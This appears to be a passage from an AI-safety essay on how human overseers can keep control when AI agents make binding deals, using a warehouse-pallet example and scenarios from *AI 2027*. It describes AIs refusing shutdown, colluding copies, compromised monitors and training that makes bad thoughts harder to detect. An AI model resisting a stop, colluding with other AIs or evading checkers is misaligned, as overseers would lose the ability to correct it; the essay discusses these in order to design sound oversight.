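People's say in a joint agent's specification has to include the power to stop the agent. Dai doubted that an AI that people can shut down could merge with one that they can't. Suppose A and B replace their agents with a joint agent that runs both warehouses, and A's staff want to be able to switch it off. B could reasonably object, because A might borrow 80 pallets on Monday and switch off the agent on Tuesday to avoid returning them. The firms could agree to let either one's staff block new loans immediately, while a short separate program returns whatever is already on loan. B would then risk losing future loans but not its pallets.

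This shows that human control and a binding deal can be compatible if the parties carefully work out what happens after a stop. Such planning doesn't help if the other side's AI refuses any stop at all, the case that worried Dai. Overseers would then have to turn the deal down or accept a successor they can't switch off.

The checker has to be independent of the systems it checks. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent AIs write the arguments for their own safety, and the older AIs meant to monitor them no longer do so properly. In the scenario about Agent-4, the AI that Chinese researchers ask to help interpret the American test results is Agent-4's ally. Overseers would do better with a small program that they wrote themselves and run on a machine that no party to the deal controls.

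No such program can check everything, so overseers would also need ways to question the systems. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, researchers take several frozen copies of Agent-4, keep them apart, and ask each about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for people, but they contradict each other on the details. This method works only if the copies can't communicate and haven't agreed on a story in advance.

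Overseers should also be careful about training a system until it passes a check. Yudkowsky points out that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts produces fewer bad thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. A checker is therefore more useful if B's agent has never been trained against it.

The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates why a legal right to refuse isn't enough. It describes a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, which they make by running across a board of options. The people who live there are supposed to obey, but nobody would expect the mice to stay in charge for long. Their consent would be a formality, because people wouldn't need anything the mice could withhold.

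A's staff are in a better position because they control the warehouse doors, so the pallets don't move if they refuse a deal. Governments could have similar power over AI systems if people control the chips and the electricity. In the plan for replacing Agent-5, the overseers' refusal would have a large effect before anyone replaces the first chip, but very little once Consensus-1 runs on most of them.

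Human overseers also need to be able to refuse a deal without suffering a severe loss. If A's staff reject the stock deal, A gets 0 instead of 2, which is tolerable. But if every other warehouse has accepted such deals and A would lose its customers by refusing, the staff will probably approve almost anything. In *AI 2027*, the alternative to Consensus-1 is a continued arms race, so both governments are eager to accept. A rule that applied to all firms, or all countries, would make it easier for each to refuse.

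Overseers could borrow DUPOC's rule and refuse a deal unless they can establish that it is acceptable. This would protect them from clever proposals they can't assess, but they would also lose some good deals. The American officials in the scenario take a similar approach when they receive their ambiguous report. They shut Agent-4 down because it is more likely than not to be dangerous, but by then the Chinese government has a stolen copy.

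Refusing to verify an AI's commitments can also protect people from threats. Leskelä notes that the target of a threat may have to do laborious work to verify that the AI will carry it out, and has little reason to bother. AI systems may therefore find it easier to commit to helpful deals than to extortion. Threats that rely on simple devices, such as a bomb on a timer, are an exception because anybody can understand them.

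Much of this is easier to arrange early, while AI systems still can't verify each other well and people control the resources those systems need. Leskelä suggests, for instance, that the arbitrator needn't begin as an AI project. People at competing AI companies and safety organisations could start it together, and decide what it checks and who can read its findings before any AI system has a stake in those decisions.
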